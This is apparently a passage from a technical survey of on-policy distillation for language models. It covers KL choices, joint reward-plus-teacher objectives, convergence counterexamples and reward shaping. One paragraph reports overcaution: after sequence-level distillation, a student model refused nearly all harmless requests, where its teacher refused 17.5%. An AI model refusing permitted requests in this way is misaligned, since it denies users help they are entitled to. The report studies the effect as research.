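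In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) invented facts to control what the student knew. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so the student could learn it only by memorizing it. The student learned 20 tables and practised using them in chains, where each step uses the previous step's result. One teacher also learned to combine the same tables in branching calculations, which require keeping several intermediate results. Another teacher learned five more tables.

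After reverse-KL distillation from the first teacher, students solved 79% of calculations with branching patterns that neither model had trained on. When the teacher was an unimproved copy of the student, they solved 0.7%. After distillation from the second teacher, students answered only 13% of questions about the new tables. Both figures are averages over four models.

Most of the difficulty with facts came from the loss. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B, and the results were nearly the same when the teacher wrote the prefixes. This is probably because reverse KL gives only a weak push to tokens the student rarely writes. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that this weak push slows learning without changing the optimum.

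Tang and Yang found a similar pattern with real questions under reverse KL. A teacher that correctly answered 85% of 809 questions about recent events left its student at 10%, slightly below the student's starting score. A mathematics teacher raised its student from 17% to 24% on competition problems excluded from training.

A branching calculation is new to the student as a whole, but the student already knows the lookups that make it up. If the student occasionally writes the right next step, the teacher's score reinforces it, and these steps can build up into solutions that the student almost never produced before. When the student lacks a fact, it has no such steps to start from. The claim that on-policy distillation adds no ability is therefore too strong, although distillation with reverse KL is a poor way to teach facts. Teachers that see extra information may be an exception, since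 Tang and Yang cite one such method that did teach new facts.

### Choosing rollouts on which the teacher is reliable

In *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to prevent bad rollouts rather than mask cut-off answers after the student has written them. They first measured how the problem grows during ordinary on-policy distillation by having the teacher complete one answer that the student began and another that it began itself. A separate scoring model rated the completion of the student's answer clearly lower on a growing share of prompts, reaching about 24% by the end of training.

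Their method, MPOPD, samples rollouts from a policy proportional to π^(1−η) T^η, where η sets the teacher's influence. This is the same kind of mixture as in the three-answer example, but here it only determines which prefixes the student trains on. Tokens that are very unlikely under either model become rare, so the rollouts seldom reach prefixes outside the teacher's distribution. Running both models for every token would be slow, so Chen and colleagues train a third model to imitate the mixture. The student then learns from these rollouts with reverse KL and clipped importance weights.

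With Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 28.5% after ordinary distillation and 35.4% after MPOPD. MPOPD also reduced average answer length from about 16,300 tokens to 9,600, so much of the gain probably came from preventing excessively long answers. Shorter answers can't explain the whole gain, because another method, VETO, kept answers almost as short and reached only 31.1%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, MPOPD's gain over ordinary distillation was only 1.5 points.

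Developers can also adapt the teacher to the student's text. Song and Zheng describe two methods for this. SCOUT keeps training the teacher on the student's prefixes as the student changes, while Prep-OPD prepares the teacher once on the starting student's prefixes and then freezes it.

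## Adding the teacher's term to the reward: joint objectives and where they end

A task reward can correct a teacher that favours wrong answers, and a joint objective trains the student on both signals at once. The most common form subtracts a multiple of the reverse KL from the expected reward:

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π‖T), with y drawn from the student

The weight β sets how much reward the student should give up to stay close to the teacher. At β = 0 the joint objective is ordinary reward training, and as β grows it approaches on-policy distillation.

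### The best policy under the combined objective

Writing the KL as an average over the student's answers and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), where π*(y) = T(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z = Σ T(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. It doesn't depend on the student, and the KL is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximum. To find it, multiply the teacher's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and renormalise. In the running example, this gives:

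| β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.797 | 0.055 | 0.627 |
| 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.760 | 0.029 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.479 | 0.518 | 0.003 | 0.790 |
| 0.1 | 0.872 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.949 |
| 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

At β = 1 the reward barely matters. It favours A over B by a factor of exp(0.4), about 1.5, but the teacher favours B by a factor of 8. A overtakes B only when exp(0.4/β) exceeds 8, which requires β below about 0.19. In general, a better answer a overtakes a worse answer b when

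β < [r(a) − r(b)] / log [T(b)/T(a)]

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, proves that the expected reward of π* never falls as β decreases. Zhang also shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the student's odds of success are the teacher's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). If the teacher solves a problem 10% of the time, the student ends at 23% with β = 1 and at 99.96% with β = 0.1. The student keeps the teacher's relative probabilities among correct answers, so as β approaches zero, π* approaches the policy a student would learn by imitating only the teacher's correct answers.

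*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that π* never does worse than the teacher on the combined objective. The same is true of the reward alone. An exact copy of the teacher would incur no penalty and earn the teacher's expected reward, so π*'s expected reward must be at least the teacher's plus π*'s own penalty. This guarantees that the student ends no worse than its teacher, but not that it reaches the optimal policy.

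### When a fixed weight misses the optimal policy

For any positive β, π* gives some probability to every answer the teacher gives. A fixed weight therefore misses the optimal policy unless the teacher already gives only the best answers, but the loss can be tiny. The language model experiments below use weights of around 0.002. With a pass-or-fail reward, a weight of 0.002 multiplies the odds of success by e⁵⁰⁰.

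Long answers can use up this margin because the KL for an answer is summed over its tokens. Suppose the best answer's log-probability under the teacher is, on average, 0.5 per token lower than that of the teacher's most likely answer. Over 2,000 tokens, the gap is 1,000, so a reward difference of 1 outweighs it only if β is below 0.001.

If the teacher gives the best answer a probability of exactly zero, the optimal student does too at any positive β, because zero multiplied by exp(r/β) is still zero. If the teacher in the example never writes A, lowering β brings the student closer to always answering B, which has a reward of 0.6. Only removing the teacher's term altogether makes A optimal again.

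Lowering β to zero helps when the teacher favors a worse answer but has already made the better one common enough for the reward to reinforce. At β = 1, the example student's probability of A rises from 0.01 to 0.149, and the chance that a group of eight contains an A rises from 8% to 72%. Ordinary reward training can continue from there. If the teacher never writes A, its term pushes A's probability down and leaves reward training with a worse starting point. Removing the term can also reduce variety when several answers are equally good. The combined objective keeps the teacher's variety among them, while the reward alone is just as high for a student that always gives the same one.

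Another option is to keep β fixed and replace the teacher. If the student reaches π* and a copy of it becomes the next teacher, the next optimum is proportional to T exp(2r/β). Zhang shows that m such replacements have the same effect as dividing β by m + 1. With β = 1 in the example, A overtakes B in the sixth phase. This reduces the original teacher's influence without a large change in any one phase, but it still can't recover an answer to which that teacher gave zero probability.

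Zhang uses a related scheme called ELGO for looped language models, which run each token through the same layers several times. ELGO builds the teacher from a copy of the model by exaggerating the change between the copy's predictions after the first and last passes. Every five steps, the current student replaces that copy if the student's KL to the teacher is low enough. A 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 62.3% after GRPO and 64.2% after ELGO, with one run of each method.

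### Token-by-token matching and forward KL

The formula for π* assumes that training accounts for how each token affects later disagreement with the teacher. Under π*, a token's probability is proportional to T(a | s) V(s, a), where V is the average of exp(r/β) over the teacher's continuations after that token. Di and colleagues found the same product of a local preference and a value for what follows when one student matches several teachers by sequence-level reverse KL.

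Most implementations use the local update, which treats each prefix as given. If it settles, a fully flexible student ends at a policy that satisfies

π(a | s) ∝ T(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where Q is the student's own expected reward after choosing a. Without a reward, the two updates end at different policies only if the student can't copy its teacher. With a reward, the endpoints can differ even for a student that can, because it never fully agrees with its teacher.

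Suppose a teacher chooses equally often between a safe method, which always gives a reward of 0.6, and a hard method, which gives a reward of 1 when it succeeds but succeeds only 1% of the time. With β = 0.15, the student learns under either update to succeed at the hard method 89% of the time, which takes it far from the teacher. The sequence-level update penalizes the choice of method for this later disagreement, so the student uses the hard method only 14% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.64. The local update ignores that penalty, so the student uses the hard method 87% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.85. The local approximation improves the reward here but can lower it in other problems, and Czarnecki and colleagues' counterexample shows that a combined update may never converge.

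Forward KL leads to a different optimum. For complete answers, setting the derivative of E[r] − β KL(T‖π) equal for every answer gives

π(y) = β T(y) / (μ − r(y))

where the constant μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.16 and an expected reward of 0.63, almost the same as with reverse KL. A overtakes B at β = 0.28, earlier than with reverse KL, but at β = 0.1 the expected reward is only 0.91 instead of 0.95. The probability left on worse answers falls roughly in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL it falls exponentially.

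Forward KL restricts the student much less when the teacher's probability is zero. It penalises the student for giving too little probability to the teacher's answers, but has no separate penalty for an answer that the teacher never gives. If the teacher gave B 90% of the time, C 10% and A never, the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.1 would give A a probability of 0.765. With β above about 0.43, A's probability would be zero. The formula assumes that A's reward is known, but a real student would still have to find A by sampling.

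### Kickstarting: reducing the weight to zero

This combination predates its use in language models. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 30 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, including maze navigation and laser tag. Their loss is

reward loss + λₖ H(T, π)

with the cross-entropy computed at states that the student itself visits. This is forward KL up to a constant, and the weight λₖ can change with the training step k. The reward loss also contains a small bonus for varied actions.

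The teacher was a small network already trained on the same tasks, and the student was a larger one. Scores are averages after 10 billion frames of experience, on a scale where 100 is human performance.

| Weight on the teacher's term | Final score |
|---|---|
| Teacher, for comparison | 39.7 |
| Student without a teacher | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 59.4 |
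| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 50.3 |
| Tuned automatically | 56.9 |

The constant weights helped at first. After 1 billion frames, the student with a weight of 1 scored 40.0, compared with 31.1 for the student without a teacher. The student with the teacher gained only 1.2 points over the next 9 billion frames, as expected from an objective whose optimum lies near the teacher.

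Every schedule that reaches zero ends with the same objective, so the ten-point spread among them must come from earlier in training. When the weight fell most slowly from 2, the student finished slightly below one that never had a teacher, even after 6 billion frames without the teacher's term. These scores average the three best agents in each population. Because nobody could have known the best schedule in advance, Schmitt and colleagues recommend population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the weaker ones periodically copy the network weights and settings of the stronger ones. This reduced λ to almost zero by 2 billion frames.

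One of the laser tag tasks shows how a teacher can help when rewards are sparse. The student had to find a single opponent in a maze, and rewards were so rare that neither the ordinary student nor an expert trained only on that task learned it. Another expert had learned the version with three opponents, where rewards are more frequent. A student trained on all the tasks, with an expert for each, learned both versions. The automatic tuning quickly reduced the weight on the failed expert to zero.

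Agarwal and colleagues' GKD brought the combination to language models. As Song and Zheng describe it, both terms use the student's own answers. The reward scores each complete answer, and the teacher supplies a next-token distribution at each of its prefixes. The reward term uses a policy gradient, and the matching term is GKD's usual loss. The first application was summarisation.

### KDRL: adding reverse KL to GRPO

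Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, applied the joint objective to long mathematical reasoning and compared several ways of building it. In the version they settled on, each token of answer i gets the weight

Âᵢ + β dₜ

where Âᵢ is the GRPO advantage, shared by the whole answer, and dₜ is the teacher log-ratio of that token. If all the answers in a group fail, Âᵢ is zero and the teacher's term still provides an update.

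They also tried adding the β-weighted sum of an answer's log-ratios to its reward before computing the GRPO advantage. Apart from GRPO's normalisation, this is the policy gradient for the exact objective that π* maximises, but training collapsed in the early steps, whereas the local approximation worked. A likely reason is that the sum is noisy. Over thousands of tokens, it can easily outweigh a reward of 0 or 1, and every token in the answer then receives the resulting advantage, including tokens that came before the disagreement.

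The choice of KL estimator turned out to matter more than its name suggests. Write d for the log-ratio of a sampled token. The estimator called k2 is ½d², and k3 is eᵈ − d − 1. On average k3 gives the correct value of the reverse KL, and k2 doesn't. But training uses their gradients, and there the situation is reversed:

k2: −d ∇log π

k3: −(eᵈ − 1) ∇log π

Training on k2 therefore gives the usual on-policy distillation update. Because eᵈ = T/π, the gradient of k3, averaged over tokens sampled from the student, is −Σ T ∇log π, the gradient of the forward KL. Individual samples of the k3 gradient can also be very large. If the student samples a token that had probability 0.001 under the student and 0.5 under the teacher, k2 weights that token by 6.2 and k3 by 499. The two estimators led to similar training rewards, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 1.4 points higher with k2.

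A third estimator, which kept only the teacher's top K tokens, destabilised training. Xu and colleagues set the teacher's probability for all other tokens to zero but left the student's distribution complete. This repeated the zero-probability problem at every token, because any probability the student put outside the top K drew a very large penalty. The shortlist method of Fu and colleagues avoids this by renormalising both models' probabilities over the same tokens.

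In the main experiment, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation that had already undergone some reinforcement learning, and the teacher was Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Each method ran for 280 training steps, with 16 answers per prompt. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before | 51.4 |
| Imitation of the teacher's correct answers | 51.5 |
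| GRPO | 54.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 56.1 |
| KDRL, β fixed at 0.002 | 56.8 |
| KDRL, β falling from 0.005 to 0.001 | 57.2 |
| Teacher | 72.5 |

The joint objective beat each of its two components, but its lead over on-policy distillation was only 0.7 to 1.1 points. All the students stayed at least about 15 points below the teacher, so the experiment doesn't test whether adding a reward lets a student pass its teacher. Comparing methods after the same number of steps also favours those with a teacher, because their steps take longer. In about 80 hours, the same hardware could complete 280 steps of KDRL, 200 of on-policy distillation or 460 of GRPO. Given equal time, GRPO roughly matched on-policy distillation on the AIME, and KDRL stayed ahead of both.

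The falling weight reached its minimum, which was above zero, after 80 steps. Its small advantage more likely comes from the path training takes than from a different optimum, because π* hardly changes at weights this low. With β fixed at 0.005, answers grew quickly, more of them hit the length limit, and the student earned less reward. A falling weight gives strong guidance early and then weakens it. Later language model work often removes the teacher completely, as the section on training stages describes.

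Xu and colleagues also used the reward to decide when to apply the teacher's term. When they applied it only to incorrect answers, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was about the same and answers were more than 10% shorter. When they applied it only to groups in which every answer was incorrect, the improvement was smaller, probably because the student received too little guidance.

In a second experiment, the student was a 3-billion-parameter base model and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, already improved with GRPO. On-policy distillation led GRPO early in training, then levelled off and fell behind. The final averages were 30.8% for distillation, 31.3% for GRPO and 32.5% for KDRL with a falling weight. The teacher scored 39.7%, so here too distillation stopped improving well before the student matched it.

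### Passing the teacher without a task reward

*Learning beyond Teacher* describes a scaled form of distillation, G-OPD, that can take a student past its teacher without a checker. For a scale λ, a teacher T and a reference model ρ, the optimal student is proportional to ρ (T/ρ)^λ. It lies between the reference and the teacher when λ is between 0 and 1, and goes past the teacher when λ is above 1. In the running example, a scale of 2 gave A a probability of 0.31, and the expected reward was 0.72.

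The formula for π* shows when this should work. Suppose the teacher came from training on a reward r that started at ρ and used a KL penalty of weight β₀. At its optimum, T is proportional to ρ exp(r/β₀), so the log-ratio contains the reward even though the student receives no reward directly. Then ρ (T/ρ)^λ is proportional to ρ exp(λr/β₀), and scaling has the same effect as repeating the teacher's training with the smaller weight β₀/λ.

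With any other teacher, the log-ratio may be only weakly related to the reward. As λ increases, the expected reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward and log (T/ρ) over the answers of the current optimum. If the reference in the example gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the ratio would be highest for B. A scale of 2 would lower the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.015. The expected reward would still rise slightly, from 0.58 to 0.603, because the probability of C would fall almost to zero, but larger scales would only bring the student closer to always answering B.

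The first experiments used the favourable case, in which the teacher is a reward-trained version of the student. A 4-billion-parameter mathematics teacher averaged 46.0% on four competitions. Ordinary distillation brought the student to 46.5%, and a scale of 1.25 brought it to 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%. But with a teacher that had trained for longer and scored 51.9%, the scaled student reached just 52.2%. The original gain may therefore have come partly from moving further in a direction in which the teacher could still improve.

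A scale of 1.5 could destabilise training and lower accuracy. *Learning beyond Teacher* attributes this to the larger scale exaggerating token log-ratios that are already large for reasons unrelated to correctness. The teachers in these experiments were trained without a KL penalty, so the exact formula for repeated reward training applies only loosely.

Scaling didn't take small students past much larger teachers. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 42.6% with ordinary distillation and 45.3% with a scale of 1.25, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 59.7%. Here the ratio between the teacher and the student's starting model reflects both what the teacher learned in post-training and how a large model differs from a small one. Using the teacher's earlier version as the reference removes much of the effect of the size difference. This improved results in a separate test with a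 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, but it requires access to that earlier model and more computation.

### Using only what the teacher learned

Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, go further and leave the student's probability out of the score. Their delta signal for a token is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to that of the teacher's base model. One of their examples is a deliberately wrong explanation in which water cools to −5°C and turns "into steam". The ordinary log-ratio of teacher to student is positive for those words because the student assigns them an even lower probability than the teacher does, but the delta signal is negative because post-training made the teacher less likely to write them.

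Unlike the ordinary log-ratio, the delta signal stays the same however the student changes, so it has no natural stopping point. Training on it alone would eventually put all the probability on the token whose probability post-training had raised by the largest factor. In G-OPD terms, this is an infinite scale with no KL penalty.

To prevent this, Heo and colleagues subtract from each signal its average under the student, and apply the delta signal only where it has the same sign as the ordinary one. The resulting method, OPD², makes no update when the student matches the teacher, but it can also make no update when they differ. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first has a probability of 0.5 under the student, 0.6 under the teacher and 0.7 under the teacher's base model. The ordinary signal favours the first token and the delta signal favours the second, so the student stays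 at 0.5. OPD² therefore has no single endpoint comparable to π*, and it has no reward to correct the student if post-training taught the teacher something unhelpful.

OPD² nevertheless did better on average than both alternatives in training runs of 100 steps. The table gives average mathematics scores for Qwen3 students, with G-OPD at a scale of 1.25. In thinking mode, the models write out long reasoning before they answer.

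| Student | Before | Ordinary distillation | G-OPD | OPD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, non-thinking | 34.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| 8B, non-thinking | 46.9 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 59.2 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| 8B, thinking | 73.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |

Most of the gain came from the delta signal. Replacing it with the ordinary signal lowered the smaller student's score from 54.6 to 50.5 in non-thinking mode. Removing the sign condition raised that score to 55.8 but lowered the thinking-mode score from 62.7 to 61.5. A stopping rule can't make much difference in runs that end long before the student reaches its teacher's level, so these results are weak evidence of what longer training would do. The extra model increased the Qwen3 students' training time by 24% to 28%.

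The method did not always help on programming tasks. A small Gemma 4 model averaged 55.2% before training, 36.9% after ordinary distillation, 45.1% after G-OPD and 49.5% after OPD². The delta signal made the drop smaller, but without a task reward, the training objective did not measure the student's decline.

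## Which combined updates converge and keep the best policy unchanged

Joint training usually adds the task reward to the local distillation update, which ignores how a token affects later disagreement with the teacher. The combined update may never converge, and if it does, the student may still not learn the policy with the highest reward. Czarnecki and colleagues analysed both problems in their 2019 study of small decision problems. They also examined guidance that uses the teacher's estimates of future reward instead of its action probabilities.

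### Six updates and what they minimise

The table sorts their methods by the three slots introduced earlier: the source of the rollouts, the loss ℓ at each prefix and the reward r̂ for each token. T(aₜ) is the teacher's probability of token t at its prefix. V(s) is the teacher's value, the average task reward the teacher would receive if it finished the answer from prefix s.

| Method | Rollouts | Loss at each prefix | Reward for token t | Function that training minimises |
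|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher distillation | Teacher's | H(T, π) | 0 | Σ H(T, π) on teacher rollouts |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | H(T, π) | 0 | None exists |
| Entropy-regularised | Student's | 0 | log T(aₜ) | −Σ log T(aₜ) on student rollouts |
| N-distill | Student's | H(T, π) | −H(T, π) at the next prefix | Σ H(T, π) on student rollouts |
| Expected entropy-regularised | Student's | H(π, T) | log T(aₜ₊₁) | −Σ log T(aₜ) on student rollouts |
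| Teacher-value reward | Student's | 0 | rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | −Σ rₜ on student rollouts |

The two entropy-regularised methods have different entries but minimise the same function, which is lowest when the student always gives the teacher's most likely answer (B in the running example). The teacher-value reward is the only method whose objective is the task reward alone. The other methods that use student rollouts have a joint version, which adds the task reward to r̂.

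### Why on-policy distillation has no loss function

When an update follows the gradient of a smooth function, a small change in parameter x alters the update to parameter y by the same amount as an equal change in y alters the update to x, because both effects are given by the function's mixed second derivative.

On-policy distillation breaks this symmetry even in answers of two tokens. Let x control the first token and y the token that follows one particular opening, which the student writes with probability p(x). The local loss gradients are

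for x: ℓ₁′(x)

for y: p(x) ℓ₂′(y)

Changing x alters how often the student reaches the second prefix, so it changes the gradient for y at a rate of p′(x) ℓ₂′(y), but changing y doesn't affect the gradient for x. Because these two rates differ, no function has these two gradients as its partial derivatives.

Czarnecki and colleagues state a general theorem to this effect for losses averaged over student rollouts. The theorem is slightly too strong because it also covers one-token answers, which have no later prefixes, so their distillation update is an ordinary gradient.

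The missing loss function doesn't always prevent convergence. If the student is tabular, with separate parameters for every prefix, its update at each prefix is the gradient of the loss there, multiplied by how often the student visits that prefix. Training on teacher rollouts uses the same gradients, multiplied by how often the teacher visits each prefix. Neither multiplier is negative, so a small on-policy step also lowers the loss on the teacher's rollouts until the student matches the teacher there. The proof requires a student that gives every token nonzero probability, as a softmax does, and an optimizer that can minimise the loss at each prefix.

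### How a reward can make the student cycle

Adding a task reward can destroy this convergence, as Czarnecki and colleagues show with a game of two moves. The student moves right first with probability p. It then moves left with probability u, and this probability is the same after either first move because the student can't tell the two positions apart. The rewards are:

| First move | Then left | Then right |
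|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −2 |
| Right | 0 | −3 |

The best policy goes right and then left, for a reward of 0. In general, the expected reward is −2 + u − p + 2pu.

The teacher can distinguish the positions, but it gives bad advice. After a first move to the right, it prefers to go right again, which earns −3. The distillation loss there is −4(1 − u), so it falls as the student moves right more often, and there is no loss anywhere else. If x and y are the logits of p and u, exact updates with very small steps change them at these rates:

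x: p(1 − p)(2u − 1)

y: u(1 − u)(1 − 2p)

When the student usually starts by going right, the teacher's loss often applies and pushes its second move to the right as well. This makes starting right the worse choice, so the student learns to start left. The teacher's loss then rarely applies, and the reward trains the student to make its second move left. That makes starting right the better choice again, and the cycle repeats.

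The quantity 1/[p(1 − p)] + 1/[u(1 − u)] stays constant because the changes in its two terms cancel. The student therefore moves along a closed curve around the point p = u = ½, where the expected reward is −1.5, and never converges.

### The missing reward

To repair the update, Czarnecki and colleagues start from the function that it appears to minimise, the average distillation loss on the student's own rollouts. Write ℓ(y) for the total loss along a rollout y. The gradient of its average has two parts:

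∇E[ℓ(y)] = E[∇ℓ(y)] + E[ℓ(y) ∇log π(y)]

The local update uses only the first part. The second part is a policy gradient with −ℓ as the reward, and it accounts for the student's influence on which prefixes it visits. A token can't affect the loss at its own prefix or at earlier ones, so its extra reward is the sum of −ℓ from the next prefix to the end of the answer. With this reward, the two parts together are the exact gradient of a real function, and adding the task reward's gradient still gives the gradient of a function.

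In the two-move game, the corrected update maximises −2 + u + 3p − 2pu. Its slope in p is 3 − 2u, which is always positive, so the student learns to start right. Once p exceeds ½, the slope in u is negative, so the student learns to go right on the second move too. The corrected update therefore converges, as guaranteed, but to a policy that consistently follows bad advice and earns −3, the lowest reward in the game.

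The weight on the teacher's loss matters more than the correction. If the weight were below 3 instead of 4, both the corrected and the uncorrected updates would converge to the best policy, because the reward for moving left second would always outweigh the teacher's push. A schedule that lowers the weight to zero, as in kickstarting, would therefore end the cycling without the correction. Czarnecki and colleagues note that researchers often force convergence by shrinking the learning rate or stopping early, which can hide the problem.

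The choice of loss also affects which policy the corrected update converges to. N-distill uses cross-entropy, which includes the teacher's entropy, so it steers the student towards prefixes where the teacher is certain. Suppose a teacher chooses equally between two openings. After one it always continues the same way, and after the other it picks at random between two continuations. A student able to copy this teacher perfectly would choose the predictable opening 66% of the time instead of 50%. Using KL as the loss removes this effect, because the total loss is then zero when the student matches the teacher.

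Expected entropy-regularised distillation keeps the same objective but changes the estimator. Like MiniLLM, it sums the current token's score over the whole vocabulary and estimates only the later scores by sampling. Czarnecki and colleagues compared it with the ordinary version in grid worlds by adding actions that did nothing. As the number of actions grew from four to about 4,000, the ordinary version learned drastically more slowly, while the expected version kept working.

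### When the correction makes language models worse

Most language model work omits the correction, according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026). With reverse KL as the loss, the corrected update is the sequence-level update described earlier. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) show in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* that this update can be much slower than the local update, even when both have the same optimum.

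The example is a sequence of choices between A and B, and the only correct sequence is A every time. If the first choice is A, the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9999 at every step. If the first choice is B, the teacher chooses at random from then on. The student starts out choosing at random everywhere, so after a first B its probabilities already exactly match the teacher's.

With 15 choices, choosing A first gives a log-ratio of 0.69, but the 14 later choices add an average of −3.91 each, for a total of about −54. Choosing B first gives a total of −8.5. The sequence-level update therefore pushes the student towards B, even though the teacher chooses B once in 10,000 times. The student can recover only after it has learned the later choices.

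Strauss and colleagues prove that for a tabular student and a teacher that grows more certain as the number of choices L increases, the sequence-level update needs a number of steps exponential in L². The local update needs a number of steps proportional to L log L. A small transformer they trained on the 15-choice problem behaved as the theory predicts.

They found a similar problem with refusals when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, but after sequence-level training the student refused nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they leave little room for disagreement with the teacher. Local training moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's for both harmful and harmless requests. Sequence-level training's preference for the approach that the student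 finds easiest to match can also help, if that approach happens to give correct answers.

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation*, do use the full gradient, partly because of the instability that Czarnecki and colleagues identified. They also replace the weight on the teacher's term with a budget. A rollout keeps its task reward if its total divergence from the teacher stays within the budget, and otherwise receives a large penalty. In the running example, always answering A has a reverse KL of 2.30, so a budget above 2.30 leaves the best policy unchanged, and a smaller budget rules that policy out.

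On mathematics problems, their students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters reasoned better and stayed within the budget more often than students trained with a weighted penalty, and their task performance was competitive. These comparisons change both the objective and the gradient, so they don't show how much the correction contributes.

### Tests in random grid worlds

Czarnecki and colleagues tested their methods on 20-by-20 grids with randomly placed walls, rewards and penalties. The student starts in the centre and can move in four directions. One move in ten goes in a random direction, and each step has a 1% chance of ending the episode. They kept only grids with a path to a reward of 10, and averaged results over 1,000 of them.

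In the experiment on rollout sources, students learned for 30,000 updates from teachers trained with Q-learning. Students reached the teacher's score in about a third as many steps with their own rollouts as with the teacher's, and a tenth as many as with random moves. Teacher rollouts were better only for matching the teacher on the teacher's own paths. The advantage of student rollouts shrank as the teacher's choices became more random, probably because a more random teacher visits more of the grid.

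In the experiment with corrupted teachers described earlier, students that fully copied the teacher finished with 2 to 4 points. Adding the task reward raised the final score to about 6.5.

A third version applies the distillation loss only in states where the teacher's value exceeds the student's. It reached about 7, which Czarnecki and colleagues describe as the teacher's full performance, presumably before they corrupted it. If training succeeds in matching the teacher in all such states, the student ends up at least as good as its teacher, though not necessarily optimal. Suppose the teacher were still better from some state. The student would then choose its next action just as the teacher does, so the teacher would have to be better from some later state too, and so on until the end. But neither has any reward left to earn there, so the teacher can't be better.

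*Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2024) applies the same framework to neural networks that play video games and control simulated robots. The method combines PPO, a policy gradient algorithm, with forward KL on the student's own states, and it omits the correction. Spigler damaged some teachers by adding random noise to their parameters. On four Atari games, the damaged teachers kept 34% of their original score, while larger students reached 46% with distillation alone and 64% with the reward added. On four games with randomly generated levels, the teachers kept 65%, and the students reached 64% with distillation alone and 71% with the reward. The uncorrected update can therefore work well in practice, although these results don't show that it converged.

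### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A joint objective normally moves the optimum towards the teacher. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of extra reward that never does this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and reward each step with the change in potential. The total reward of a rollout becomes

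Σₜ [rₜ + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Σₜ rₜ + Φ(final state) − Φ(prompt)

The intermediate potentials cancel, and the prompt's potential doesn't depend on what the student writes. So if every final state has zero potential, the extra reward shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This also holds for small students, because the best policy they can represent doesn't change.

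Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some problem, unless we assume more about the problem. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for approaching a goal but loses nothing for moving away can keep collecting the bonus by going back and forth. The teacher log-ratio is not a potential difference either. Its total over an answer is log [T(y)/π(y)], which is 2.30 for A and −1.95 for C in the running example, so adding it to the reward can change which policy is best.

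Potential-based shaping can change the best policy when final states have nonzero potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, and with a starting potential of zero, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the goal with no reward. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the correct order.

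With language models, this mistake can arise when a value network also scores finished answers. If it gave the finished answer A a potential of 0.3 and B a potential of 0.9, the totals would be 1.3 for A and 1.5 for B, and training would favour B. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) deliberately departs from the condition by letting failed answers keep their final potential as partial credit. This makes the reward less sparse but can change which policy is optimal. If the credit equals the fraction of steps solved, a policy that always solves nine steps out of ten would earn 0.9 without ever succeeding, while one that solves every step half the time and none otherwise would average 0.5.

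The standard guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on the expected remaining length, warns that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes during training. However, the potential terms still cancel within a rollout if the potential stays fixed for that whole rollout. A policy gradient that uses complete rollouts can therefore update the potential between batches without changing the optimal policy.

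### Using the teacher's value as the potential

The teacher-value reward uses V as the potential. For a language model with a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, V(s) is the teacher's chance of success if it takes over at prefix s. A token that lowers this chance from 0.6 to 0.2 immediately receives a reward of −0.4. The value of a finished answer is zero because no reward remains, so the true value function meets the condition on final states.

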